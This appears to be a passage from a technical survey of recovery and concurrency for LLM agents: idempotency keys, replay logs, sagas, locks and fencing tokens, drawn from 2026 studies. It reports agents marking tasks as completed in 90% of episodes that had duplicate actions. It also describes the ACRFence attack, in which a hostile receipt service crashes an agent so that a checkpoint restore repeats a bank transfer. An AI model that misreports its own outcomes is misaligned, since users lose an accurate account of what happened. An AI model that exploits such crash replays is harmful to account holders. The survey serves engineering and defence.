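To test the contract's effect directly, Li let every harmful-if-repeated write accept a key and changed nothing else. Four models attached keys in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. He then added a *guard*, a small program between agent and service that attaches keys automatically and checks before any retry. The rates for each fault were:

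| Fault | Original contracts | Keys available | Keys available, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Server error after success | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Late commit (90 seconds) | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The duplicates that remained under late commits all came from retries that did not share a key with the first attempt. In 432 cases the agent resent a write with its original key, and none of these produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these produced duplicates. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. A harness that assigns one key to each intended action and overrides any key the model supplies should prevent this, though Li proposes that change without testing it.

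### The price of waiting

Waiting is the only other way to handle late commits without giving up on the task. Li tested a policy that waits a set time after the original request, plus any documented lag, before it checks and resends. The percentages are the share of episodes in which every required action happened exactly once, and the minutes are simulated time.

| Policy | Delay always 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
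|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% (2.9 min) | 34% (2.8 min) |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% (3.2 min) | 42% (2.9 min) |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% (3.8 min) | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% (6.2 min) | 67% (6.1 min) |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84% (49.9 min) |
| Keys on every write, with guard | 93% (1.5 min) | 94% (1.5 min) |

Waiting works well if the delay is short and known, and here it beat keys as agents used them. If a few requests take very long, an hour's wait still misses some of them. The figures in the right-hand column depend on the delays Li chose, which he did not base on measurements of real services. A policy with access to hidden requests, which waited only as long as necessary, reached 99% at an average of 19.5 minutes, still far slower than using keys.

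### What the harness adds

The three production harnesses and the minimal one had similar duplicate rates, between 26% and 30%. Li's conclusion that the harness barely matters is too broad. He gave them all the same instructions and allowed them only the sandbox's tools, which removed some of the differences between them. A harness can also cause many duplicates if it retries automatically, which is a common default in the libraries programs use to call services. When Li added automatic retries, the share of exactly-once episodes dropped from 72% to 50%, because the retries turned every lost reply into a duplicate before the model saw an error.

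Under the original contracts, the guard helped the weakest of the four models, raising MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59% to 76%. It made no difference to Claude Opus 5.5, which stayed at 77%. With GPT-6 Sol, it increased duplicates under late commits from 50% to 71%. GPT-6 Sol asked the operator for help less often after receiving messages that the guard would check before any repeat, but the guard couldn't detect delayed requests either.

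Users get little warning of duplicate actions. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. This is part of a wider problem with how agents report their own success.

### How far to trust the numbers

LIMBO is a single preprint on simulated services. Its results are less precise than the number of episodes suggests, because the episodes come from only twelve templates and those built from the same template tend to turn out alike. GPT-6 Astra duplicated late commits in 25% of episodes, with a 95% interval of 13% to 42%. Li reached every model through a single gateway with default settings. He added the experiments on waiting and on using keys for every write after registering his plans, so they count as exploratory.

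The tasks probably overstate how careful agents are in ordinary use, because each instruction ended by asking that every action happen exactly once. When Li removed that request, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check can resolve and from 58% to 71% under late commits. The first increase came mostly from the weaker models. Removing the notes about lag from the tool descriptions also raised duplicates, from 22% to 34%.

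Three other studies from 2026 examine the same problem with smaller or simpler tests, and Li takes ideas from two of them. Sun's *Did It Happen?* uses 81 software-engineering templates to compare pairs of identical timeouts, where the action succeeded in one case but not in the other. By Li's account, five models retried without checking about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key, which is far worse than the 0.5% in LIMBO. Stronger models and the "exactly once" sentence may explain some of the gap, but nobody has run the two tests on the same models. *IdempotencyBench*, by Gopnal Swamy, uses scripted agents instead of models and argues that exactly-once behaviour depends on the system that runs the agent, not on its prompt. LIMBO's results support this for delayed and redelivered requests, but for lost replies the wording of the prompt clearly matters too.

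*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests a wrapper that checks whether an action took effect before allowing a retry. The experiment used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks with 25 runs per setting. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the duplicate rate from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. However, the baseline was weak because its prompt told the agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. In a smaller comparison, a version that checked but never retried had 20% duplicates, against 28% for the full wrapper, so most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

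When Li rebuilt the wrapper for LIMBO, it barely changed the exactly-once success rate of strong models, which check even without it. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77% and GPT-6 Sol went from 79% to 78%. The results are compatible if the wrapper works by adding this check.

### Preventing duplicates is not enough

An agent that never retries creates no duplicate orders, but the customer may never receive the order. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore scores a retry on both its result and whether the evidence justified it. It allows a retry if a valid idempotency key protects it, or if the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without effect and can't run later.

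In one test, models saw the original key and a second, invalid one, along with a full explanation of how keys work. When the invalid key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna used the right key in 10 of 40 decisions. When the label was "Alternative key string", it did so in 39 of 40. Two larger models in the same family, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The test covers four artificial tasks, but it is another reason not to let the model choose the key.

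A poorly worded task can also make an agent too cautious. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) found only 39 valid recoveries in 576 episodes where the first write had never happened. With clearer task wording, all 576 succeeded. In a separate set of 288 episodes, explaining what counted as the intended effect was enough for 276 to succeed. A low recovery score may therefore reflect vague instructions more than a weak model.

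Even when idempotency keys prevent duplicate actions, a system may be unable to establish what happened before a crash. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's harness after an action and then replayed the request. The full system, which combined keys, a ledger and checks against the service, repeated none of 200 actions, while simpler versions repeated 117. Without the checks, the system still made no duplicates, but it couldn't establish what had happened in any of 100 crashes after a completed action. Xu replayed recorded model responses, so the experiment tested the surrounding software, not how a model reacts.

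*UndoBench* (2026) reports similar results with live models. In 960 runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, services that recognised repeated requests allowed no duplicates. Some runs still failed, mostly because the model provider rejected a request before the agent called any tool, and in four cases because the model wrote an empty or unreadable tool call later in the task.

### What better models can fix

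Idempotency keys carry over, but the harness should create the key, save it before the first attempt and reuse it on retries. Keys work only if the caller repeats the same key with the same request. Strong models usually do, but the exceptions account for the late-commit duplicates that remained in LIMBO. Conditional writes carry over unchanged. In LIMBO, the strong models made no duplicates on writes that were harmless to repeat, including a conditional change to a ticket's status.

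When a reply is lost, a status query works for agents as it does in conventional software. Better models have already removed most of this problem, but weaker models still benefit from a harness that runs the query for them. A status query does not protect against late requests unless the service publishes a limit on how late a request can run, and conventional software needs that limit just as much.

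Better judgement still helps somewhat with late requests. GPT-6 Astra's 25% was well below the 46% to 72% of the other strong models, and in one recorded run it avoided a duplicate by asking the operator, though an agent that stops to ask leaves the job unfinished. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) recommends that agents also stop when the evidence and the contract don't support a retry, and either report the outcome as unknown or hand the task over.

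With redelivery, Astra did no better than the others, at 74%. The owner of the service has to fix that one, by accepting keys.

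## Crash recovery, replay and undo in workflow engines

A retry after a timeout works only if the harness is still running and still has the request it sent. After a crash, the harness has only what it saved. Workflow engines therefore log the result of every step, and this also works for agents if the log includes the model's replies. Undoing the finished steps of a failed job is harder for agents, because each undo has to be prepared before the job runs, when nobody yet knows which steps the agent will take.

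### Replaying a run from its log

Suppose a developer writes the shoe purchase as a fixed workflow with three outside calls: reserve the shoes, authorise the payment and place the order. The engine runs the code and stores each call's result where a crash can't erase it. Temporal, for example, keeps a list of events that only grows, while DBOS uses a database, according to *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026). Now suppose the machine fails after the second call.

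In the process that Jiang, Pan and Wu (2026) describe in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows*, the engine then reruns the workflow code from the beginning. When the code requests the reservation, the engine returns the reservation number from the log without contacting the shop, and it does the same for the payment. The log has no result for the order, so the engine sends that request and continues from there.

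Temporal, DBOS and Restate match logged results to calls by their position in the sequence. The workflow code must therefore be *deterministic*, meaning that it makes the same calls in the same order whenever it gets the same results. Suppose the code checks the clock and, only if it is after 5 p.m., starts by asking the warehouse for a delivery date. The original run started at 4:59 and skipped that call, but a replay at 5:05 makes it, and the first result in the log is a reservation number instead of a date. At best, the engine detects the mismatch and stops. Developers avoid this problem by having the engine log every clock reading and random number along with the results of outside calls.

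### A crash before the log entry

A workflow engine can't charge a card and write to its log in one indivisible step, because the charge happens on someone else's computer. If the engine's machine crashes after the charge but before the log write, the customer has paid and the log has no record of it. This is the *output commit problem*. Restoring a system's state doesn't take back what it has already sent to the outside world.

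Engineers narrow the gap by saving a note of each request before sending it. If a request has a note but no result after a crash, its outcome is unknown. Jiang and colleagues compare policies for recovering from a crash with *k* calls under way. If the system stops and waits for an operator to settle the open calls, it makes no silent duplicates. If the operator declares the calls abandoned and lets the system repeat them, up to *k* actions may happen twice. An idempotency key at the service removes the risk of duplicates.

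After a restart, *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime for long-lived agents, may query the service for a receipt, if the service offers one, but it never simply resends an unresolved request. *Nexus* (2026), which runs agents across cloud servers and devices, also doesn't automatically repeat actions whose outcome is uncertain. Neither system can do more on its own. As *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* points out, saving a request locally doesn't give the receiving service the record it would need to recognise a duplicate.

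### A $500 transfer, made twice

Agents add a further problem to those of conventional software. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a bank transfer. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank completes the transfer. The agent then calls a receipt service, which returns a malformed response that crashes the agent. The agent framework restores a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the agent's state, from just before the transfer. The agent repeats the transfer but makes up a new reference number. Because the bank detects duplicates by reference number, it pays again, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

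Zheng and colleagues reproduced this with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The transfer went out twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one. They present this as an attack in which Bob controls the receipt service and crashes the agent on purpose, but an ordinary bug in that service would have the same result. The test covers only one model and a few runs. Still, the duplicate only requires the model to choose a new reference number for what looks like a new transfer, which is not strange behavior.

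Zheng and colleagues found that none of 12 widely used agent frameworks enforces exactly-once behaviour for tool calls. Users had reported duplicate e-mails in CrewAI and duplicate charges in n8n. Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a single-use approval that the agent has already used. In two tests, a service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it a second time, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it.

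Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible call and having a second model compare any call made after a restore with that log. If the new call means the same as a logged one, the agent gets the logged result back. If it differs, for instance in the recipient, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. They did not implement this, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be deceived.

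### Saving the model's reply first

A simpler remedy, which needs no second model, is for the harness to save each of the model's replies before acting on it. A restarted run can then use the saved reply instead of asking for a new one. The framework in the example lost the request that the model wrote because it restored a conversation from before the transfer.

In LogAct, Balakrishnan and colleagues write every model output to a durable log before anything acts on it. They note that this makes replay of the conversation deterministic even though the model is not. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) propose the same for teams of agents, with idempotency keys that the orchestrating software derives from the task's identifier, but they don't test the scheme.

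With the reply saved and the key fixed by the harness, the outcome depends on when the crash comes:

| The crash comes | Already saved | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harness saves the model's reply | Earlier steps | The harness calls the model again; the new reply may differ, but nothing has acted on the old one |
| After it saves the reply, before it sends the request | Request and key | The harness sends the saved request |
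| After the service acts, before the harness saves the result | Request and key | The harness sends the saved request, and the service recognises the key |
| After the harness saves the result | Request and result | The harness uses the saved result |

The harness has the same information in the two middle rows, so it can't tell whether the service has acted, but with a key it doesn't need to. If the service doesn't accept keys, the output commit problem remains, and the harness has to check, ask or stop, as a conventional engine would. Replay therefore carries over with changes, and the remaining gap also exists in conventional engines.

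Replay reproduces whatever the log contains, including the cause of the crash, and this limitation matters more for agents. If the harness had logged the malformed receipt, replay would have read it and crashed again. Replay also repeats a model's bad decisions. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) argues that when a workflow's steps are model calls, the recovery strategy has to allow for the possibility that the model's reasoning, not the infrastructure, is at fault. In that case, the harness should keep the results of completed actions but ask the model for a new reply from the point of the error.

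### Why temperature zero is not repeatable

It would also help if the model gave the same reply every time. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. In practice, the same input often gives different outputs even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most probable token and the output should stay the same.

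The cause is rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A model computes a huge number of these sums for every token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the sums can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

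*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, who ran models at temperature zero in 12 configurations that varied the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and the number of requests processed together. Across these configurations, accuracy on a set of mathematics competition problems varied by up to 9%, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models' answers diverged on almost every problem, usually within the first hundred tokens.

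He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation in hosted models' output to batching. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers. The reply to one user can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Their *batch-invariant* routines keep the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size. This removes the variation on any one type of GPU but makes matrix multiplications about 20% slower. *Accelerating the Mitigation* presents ReproFuse, which gets identical results across different types of GPU too, by using only arithmetic that they all round the same way.

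Randomness at temperature zero is therefore largely an engineering choice, and a provider can remove it by accepting slower computation. But a repeatable model is a poor substitute for a log, which keeps the original reply even if the input or the model changes. The model repeats its reply only if its input is identical to the last character, and a restarted agent may receive a new timestamp, a changed search result or a message about the crash. The provider may also have replaced the model in the meantime.

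### Sagas and compensation

Sometimes a run can't continue even after a perfect recovery. For example, the shop may have sold the last pair of shoes to another customer after the card company authorised the payment. The engine then has to undo the finished steps.

Databases do this by keeping all changes provisional until the whole transaction succeeds, but a shop and a card company don't share a database, and a job that takes days can't keep other customers locked out. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* for such cases in 1987. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, state the rule as follows. The job consists of steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, each of which either happens completely or not at all. Each step *T*ᵢ has a compensation *C*ᵢ. The engine then guarantees one of two sequences:

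- *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ, if every step succeeds
- *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₁, if step *T*ⱼ fails

If the shop reserves the shoes (*T*₁) and the card company holds the money (*T*₂), but the order then fails (*T*₃), the engine releases the money (*C*₂) and then the shoes (*C*₁). It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

A saga guarantees less than a database transaction. Other customers saw the shoes as sold out for a while, and the cardholder may have had another purchase declined because of the hold. The guarantee also assumes that compensations work. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* notes that a compensation needs its own permissions, can fail, and may not reverse every consequence. For example, cancelling a hotel room may incur a fee, and an e-mail can't be unsent.

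Agents make compensations harder to prepare. In a conventional saga, the developer writes *C*ᵢ along with *T*ᵢ before either runs, and can test both. An agent decides on *T*ᵢ during the run, and if it can write and execute its own code, *T*ᵢ may be a program nobody has seen before. Working out the undo afterwards is often too late. For example, an overwritten price can be restored only if someone saved the old price before the change.

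Researchers have tried having a model or the system supply the missing compensations. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such designs. SagaLLM generates the compensations when it constructs the workflow, while STRATUS keeps a stack of executed actions, which an "Undo Agent" uses to revert them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a model to find the right compensation and fill in its inputs, either of which the model can get wrong. This objection is serious because SagaLLM then depends on another model call to repair a model's failed plan.

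Attaching the compensation to the tool is safer. The developer of a hotel-booking tool knows that cancelling a booking undoes it, regardless of which agent calls the tool or in what order. Mraz and colleagues propose that every operation a service offers should declare whether it only reads, whether repeating it is harmless, and whether and how it can be reversed. They regard the optional tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol as an early step towards this. Sagas carry over, with changes, to agents that use such tools. They also work for arbitrary code that an agent writes on the spot, but only if the code runs on a copy that the harness can discard.

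*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory and state, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Fixed workflows and agents that choose their path

Many products that their makers call agents are fixed workflows with model calls in them. For example, a program that sorts customer complaints may ask a model to classify each message and then route the message by ordinary rules. Established workflow engines can run such programs without modification. The engine treats the model call like any other operation with an unpredictable result, logging the reply and returning the logged reply on replay. The developer can write the compensations in advance because the possible steps are known.

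Balakrishnan and colleagues disagree with Ewen and colleagues about agents that choose each step themselves, objecting that nobody can lay out such an agent's path in advance. Each side is right about a different part of recovery.

A harness can replay an agent's run even if nobody knew the path beforehand, because its loop of model calls and tool calls is itself deterministic. Only the model replies and tool results can vary, so if the log holds both, the loop will follow the same path again. LogAct restores an agent's conversation this way. Undo does require knowing the path beforehand, because a log of what an agent did contains no instructions for reversing it.

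Jiang and colleagues study a case in between, where a model writes the whole workflow as a script and an engine runs it. If the script fails halfway, the model rewrites it, and the new script runs against the old log. The new script may repeat work that has already succeeded. It may also change a finished request, such as the prompt for an image, and get the old image back, because the engine matches results by position and doesn't compare the content of requests.

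The system identifies each call by its place in the script, its parallel branch and its repetition count. Before a revised script runs, a check rejects it if any finished call has moved or changed. A second check stops the script during the run if a finished call now carries different content. In one test with a live image service, the script had to make six images in parallel, and the system needed seven paid calls where a full repeat would have needed twelve. The saving disappears when the steps run one after another and only the last has failed, since a conventional engine doesn't repeat the earlier steps either.

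The check also rejects some harmless edits. In one repair, the model moved an image request into a separate function, a routine way of tidying code. The request was unchanged, but its new place made it look like new work, so the system stopped the script before it could pay for the image again. Jiang and colleagues prove that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable for any identifier based only on a call's immediate surroundings. An identifier that ignores the call's place will give identical-looking requests in different parts of the script the same result, while one that includes the place will change when the call is moved. When they identified calls by content alone, every move passed the check, but the system twice returned a result that belonged to a different call across four repairs.

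### Three recovery designs and their results

LogAct divides an agent into parts that communicate only through the shared log. One part calls the model and logs the action it proposes, others vote on whether to allow the action, and an *executor* carries it out. The executor is meant to carry out each action at most once, so after a crash it logs that it has restarted instead of repeating the last action. The model then proposes actions to find out how much of the last one was completed, and the voting parts vote on these as usual. Balakrishnan and colleagues call this *semantic recovery* and acknowledge that it can't guarantee a clean result, because it relies on the model's judgement.

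The demonstration is a job that computes a checksum for each of 2,000 folders of source code. In one run, the first agent was so slow that it reached its time limit with only 1,184 folders finished. A second agent read the first one's log, counted the finished lines in the output file and noticed that the code was listing files in a needlessly slow way. About half a minute after the first agent stopped, the second began on the remaining 816 folders with faster code and finished them in 0.36 seconds. This is a single run, and recovery was easy because the output file showed exactly how much work was complete and computing a checksum twice does no harm. A half-finished series of payments would be a much better test.

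SagaLLM records more about each step so that it can undo the right ones. It stores each step's inputs and results, the model's reasons, the compensation, and a graph of which steps depend on which. If a flight booking fails, the system uses the graph to find and cancel the hotel and train bookings that relied on it. Separate agents with short contexts check the work, because Chang and Geng doubt that a model can reliably check itself. They report that the system kept to constraints better than a single model did when plans were disrupted in exercises such as timing a Thanksgiving dinner and coordinating a wedding. These exercises mostly measure planning, so they give little evidence about whether compensations work on real services.

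*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) avoids some compensations by delaying irreversible actions. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation e-mail. Atomix makes the bookings at once, because it can cancel them (perhaps for a fee). It holds the e-mail back, reports it to the agent as queued, and sends it only if all the bookings succeed. If one fails, Atomix cancels the others in reverse order and discards the e-mail.

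Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 tasks from the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves customers of a simulated shop. They used GPT-4.1 and gave every tool call a 30% chance of a fault, far more than a real service would produce. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicates or unfinished changes.

| Method | Clean successes |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% (17 of 30) |
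| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 53% (16 of 30) |
| Six other methods, including plain saga compensation | 0–7% |

The difference between the first two rows is well within chance, and they also tied on the full set of 114 tasks. For getting a job finished despite faults, replay alone did as well as the more elaborate design. The poor result for plain sagas is probably no accident either, since undoing a customer's order leaves a tidy state but not a completed task. (All the methods are versions that Mohammadi and colleagues built for the comparison, not the original systems.)

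Atomix has the advantage with irreversible actions. In a separate test, it stopped all 500 e-mails that should not have been sent and released all 500 that should have been. That result depends on someone correctly labelling e-mail as irreversible. An agent also can't delay an e-mail if it needs the reply before it can continue. This would be a bigger problem for *Cordon* (2026), which holds back all external actions until the whole task has passed validation. Atomix also doesn't solve the output commit problem. It runs as a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim exactly-once behaviour if that process crashes.

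### Upgrades during long runs

If developers change a workflow's code while a run waits weeks for an approval, the engine will replay the run's old log through the new code, and the calls may no longer match the log. An established remedy, available in Temporal, is to tie a run to the version of the code it started on, so that old runs finish on the old code while new runs use the new version. Developers can also mark a change as compatible with earlier logs, but the engine can't check that they are right.

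Pinning the code is not enough for agents, because much of what determines their behaviour lies outside the code. *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (Mozafari, 2026) gives the example of an agent that assesses a supplier. It collects evidence under the company's current policy, saves its findings and waits for a manager's approval. While it waits, other staff publish a stricter policy, rebuild the search index for a new *embedding model* (the model that converts text to numbers for searching) and change the meaning of a risk score without renaming the tool that reports it. After the approval, every call succeeds, but the agent may retrieve the wrong evidence, read the score backwards and combine findings made under two different policies.

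Mozafari built this workflow in LangGraph, a popular open-source framework that saves an agent's state so it can resume later. By default, LangGraph allowed all the mismatches he tested. Storing a version number for the workflow, as LangGraph's documentation recommends, preserved the old code path but not the old policy, index or tools. Recording which versions the agent used revealed the mismatches only after the damage was done. Fixing the exact version of every resource at the start prevented all the mismatches, as long as the full list of resources was known by then.

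But a list drawn up at the start of a run doesn't cover tools the agent discovers later, so Mozafari's own system, SemIso, extends the list during the run. Whenever the agent needs something new, SemIso picks the newest version compatible with everything already in use. The checks took microseconds. He tested SemIso with scripted components in place of a live model, so the tests measured whether the versions matched but not whether the agent's reports improved.

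It is unclear how often this goes wrong in practice. Mozafari found that 54 of the 100 most popular public projects using LangGraph save state so they can resume later, and that 4 of those 54 combined saved state with resources that could change after the state was saved. This shows only that a mismatch was possible, and the companies running this software may have safeguards outside the published code.

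A pinned run that resumes after three months will apply a three-month-old policy, which is the wrong choice if the company changed the policy because the old one was unsafe. Mozafari leaves the decision whether to pin to the application. A compliance report may need one consistent basis throughout, while a research assistant may do better with current sources that are merely compatible with each other. Pinning also requires someone to keep the old versions available, and he did not measure that overhead. If a pinned version no longer exists, a strictly pinned run has to stop.

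## Several agents working on shared state

A recovery log protects one run from its own crashes, but it doesn't stop a second agent from changing the same files while the first is working. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* gives an example with two agents. Each had its own *worktree*, a separate working copy of the project, and each wrote a different *migration* (a file of changes to a database's structure) numbered 267.

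Databases have long had ways to handle conflicts over shared state, and these work for agents if software enforces them. They help much less when two agents' changes merge cleanly as text but contradict each other in meaning.

### A lost update and three remedies

Meiklejohn calls the collision a *lost update*. Two writers read the same state, each works out a change from it, and the later write erases the earlier one. Here both agents presumably saw 266 as the latest number and added one.

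A *lock* lets only one agent at a time use the folder. The first agent takes the lock, reads 266, writes 267 and releases the lock. The other agent waits, then reads 267 and writes 268.

With a *version check*, also called optimistic concurrency control, no agent waits. Every write is a conditional write, which succeeds only if the folder hasn't changed since the agent last read it. Suppose both agents read version 41 of the folder. The first write succeeds and creates version 42. The store rejects the other agent's write because it refers to version 41, so that agent reads the folder again and writes 268.

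With *isolated branches*, each agent works on its own copy, and a tool such as Git combines the copies at the end. Git normally reports a conflict when two branches add files with the same name but different contents. The overwrite therefore probably happened outside a normal merge, though Meiklejohn doesn't explain how. Separate worktrees alone didn't protect him, because the protection comes from comparing the copies.

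Locks work well if each holder finishes quickly, and version checks work well if redoing rejected work takes little time or compute. Database transactions usually take milliseconds, but an agent may work for minutes or hours. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same resources. When agents held their locks for the whole task, they ran only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another, with 0.81 deadlocks per trial. When a failed version check discarded an agent's whole run, the agents ran at 0.93 times the speed of working in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

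These are the strict textbook versions, which protect everything an agent has read as well as what it writes. Checking a single write takes much less work, since the agent in the migration example only has to reread the folder and pick a new number. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, replaced locks with such checks in a system of many coding agents. With locks, twenty agents had slowed to the output of two or three, and the checks were simpler and more robust.

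### An agent that resumes too late

Locks usually expire after a set time, so that a crashed agent doesn't hold one forever. Suppose agent A takes a ten-minute lock on the migrations folder and then gets stuck in a tool call for fifteen minutes. The lock expires, and agent B takes it and writes migration 267. When A's tool call returns, its conversation still contains the message that it holds the lock, so A overwrites B's migration 267 with its own. A is the zombie agent from Balakrishnan's list.

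A *fencing token* prevents the overwrite. The lock service gives each new holder a higher number than the last, say 33 for A and 34 for B. The harness attaches the number to every write, and the store rejects any write whose number is lower than the highest it has received. Once B has written with 34, A's late write with 33 fails.

The tokens don't block A's write if A resumes after B has taken the lock but before B has contacted the store, because 33 is still the highest number there. B should therefore register its token with the store before reading anything.

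The model doesn't have to do anything for fencing to work if the harness supplies the number, but the store must compare numbers. An ordinary file system doesn't, though a developer can put a small program in front of it that does. An outside service that ignores the number will accept the late write. There seem to be no published tests of fencing with agents, but there is little reason to expect the store's comparison to work differently for them.

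### Deadlocks and message storms

Agents that need several locks can block each other permanently. *DPBench* (2026) tests this with the dining philosophers problem. When five agents acted at the same moment without messages, they deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three other models in between. A single round of messages just before they acted didn't measurably help. When the agents took turns, four of the six models tested had no deadlocks. Copies of one model probably tend to make the same choice at the same moment, and if every agent picks up the fork on the same side, none can get the second fork it needs.

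In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), the small model Qwen3-14B deadlocked in 87% to 90% of episodes, with or without extra reinforcement learning. The reward could be high even when nobody ate, so a developer who looked only at the reward could miss the deadlock.

The textbook remedy is to number the forks and have everyone pick up the lower-numbered one first, so the diners can't end up waiting on each other in a circle. Agents often can't do this because they discover what they need as they go. Databases have another remedy, *wound-wait*, in which an older job takes the lock from a younger one, which then starts again. *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, from the database company Chroma, describes a prototype that does this for agents editing shared pages. A database would undo the interrupted job's changes, but the prototype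 leaves them in place and relies on the model to make sensible edits from there.

In a *message storm*, messages trigger more messages until the agents do little but handle them. If every agent in a team writes to every other, ten agents send 90 messages per round and a hundred send 9,900. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises MAS-FIRE, a tool that injects faults into agent teams. Its 15 fault types include message storms and message cycles. Networks limit how often a message can be forwarded and how many messages each sender may send. A harness can do the same because it delivers the agents' messages, though a strict limit may block an important message.

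Agents can also keep triggering each other without any storm. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and another must set *y* to half of *x*. If both numbers start at 8, the first agent sets *x* to 4, the second responds by setting *y* to 2, the first then sets *x* to 1, and so on without end. If the agents ran in a fixed order, each would act once and the job would be finished, whichever went first.

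### What the impossibility argument proves

*Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem* argues against waiting for smarter models, using a formal definition of the agents' task. Many different programs can satisfy a prompt such as "an app to track recipes". Agents write separate parts, which fit together only if they all match the same program. If the networking agent picks a library with an unusual interface, for example, the agent that assembles the app has to build around it. The agents therefore have to reach consensus on one program, and the post applies the 1985 theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson to them.

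The theorem concerns two or more processes that choose between two values by sending messages. Every message eventually arrives but can take any length of time, and one process may stop without warning. Under these conditions, no deterministic protocol can guarantee all three of these properties: the processes never decide on different values, either value can be the outcome, and the processes always reach a decision.

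The theorem shows that any protocol that meets the first two conditions has at least one possible run that never reaches a decision. This is a stronger result than the failure to agree "in bounded time" that the post describes. The proof starts from a situation in which both outcomes are still possible and shows that some order of message deliveries keeps both possible forever.

To apply this to agents, the post assumes that messages to an agent can wait indefinitely, because an agent reads them only when it finishes its current reasoning or tool call. It also assumes that agents crash, for instance by starting a script that never ends or killing their own process. Both assumptions are realistic for a harness that sets no limits, but engineers have several ways around the theorem.

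Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer showed in 1988 that consensus is possible if message delays eventually stay within some limit and enough processes keep working. A harness can impose a limit with a timeout, for example by ending every tool call after ten minutes. The timeout will sometimes cut off an agent that was only slow, and fencing tokens then block that agent's late writes.

Michael Ben-Or showed in 1983 that randomisation lets processes reach agreement with probability 1, provided that fewer than half of them crash. The processes toss coins when their votes don't settle the matter. A language model's random sampling can't replace such a protocol, which has to count the votes and use the coin at the right step. The harness could run the protocol, but timeouts are simpler.

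*A single coordinator*, either an agent or a person, can make the shared decisions. The post's objection is that when a supervisor merges one design, other agents may have to discard work that doesn't fit. This wastes work but doesn't make coordination impossible, and less is wasted if the coordinator decides before the work starts. The theorem still applies in that everything stops if the coordinator crashes, but a coding team can usually wait for a restart. Lin describes such a design, in which planners create tasks and workers complete them without talking to each other. By the company's own account, hundreds of workers changed the same branch with few conflicts, but it gives no controlled comparison.

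The argument also has a gap that none of these replies addresses. Consensus protocols choose among options that participants have proposed, but agents often make incompatible choices without proposing them first. *The Specification Gap* (2026) describes two agents that wrote parts of one program for managing students, courses and scores. One stored all three as lists and the other as dictionaries, which need different code. An agent given the specification combined the parts and passed 30 of 31 tests, while an agent given only a report of the conflicts passed 2. This is one example, but it suggests that a written decision helps more than a warning that the agents disagree.

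### Changes that merge cleanly and contradict each other

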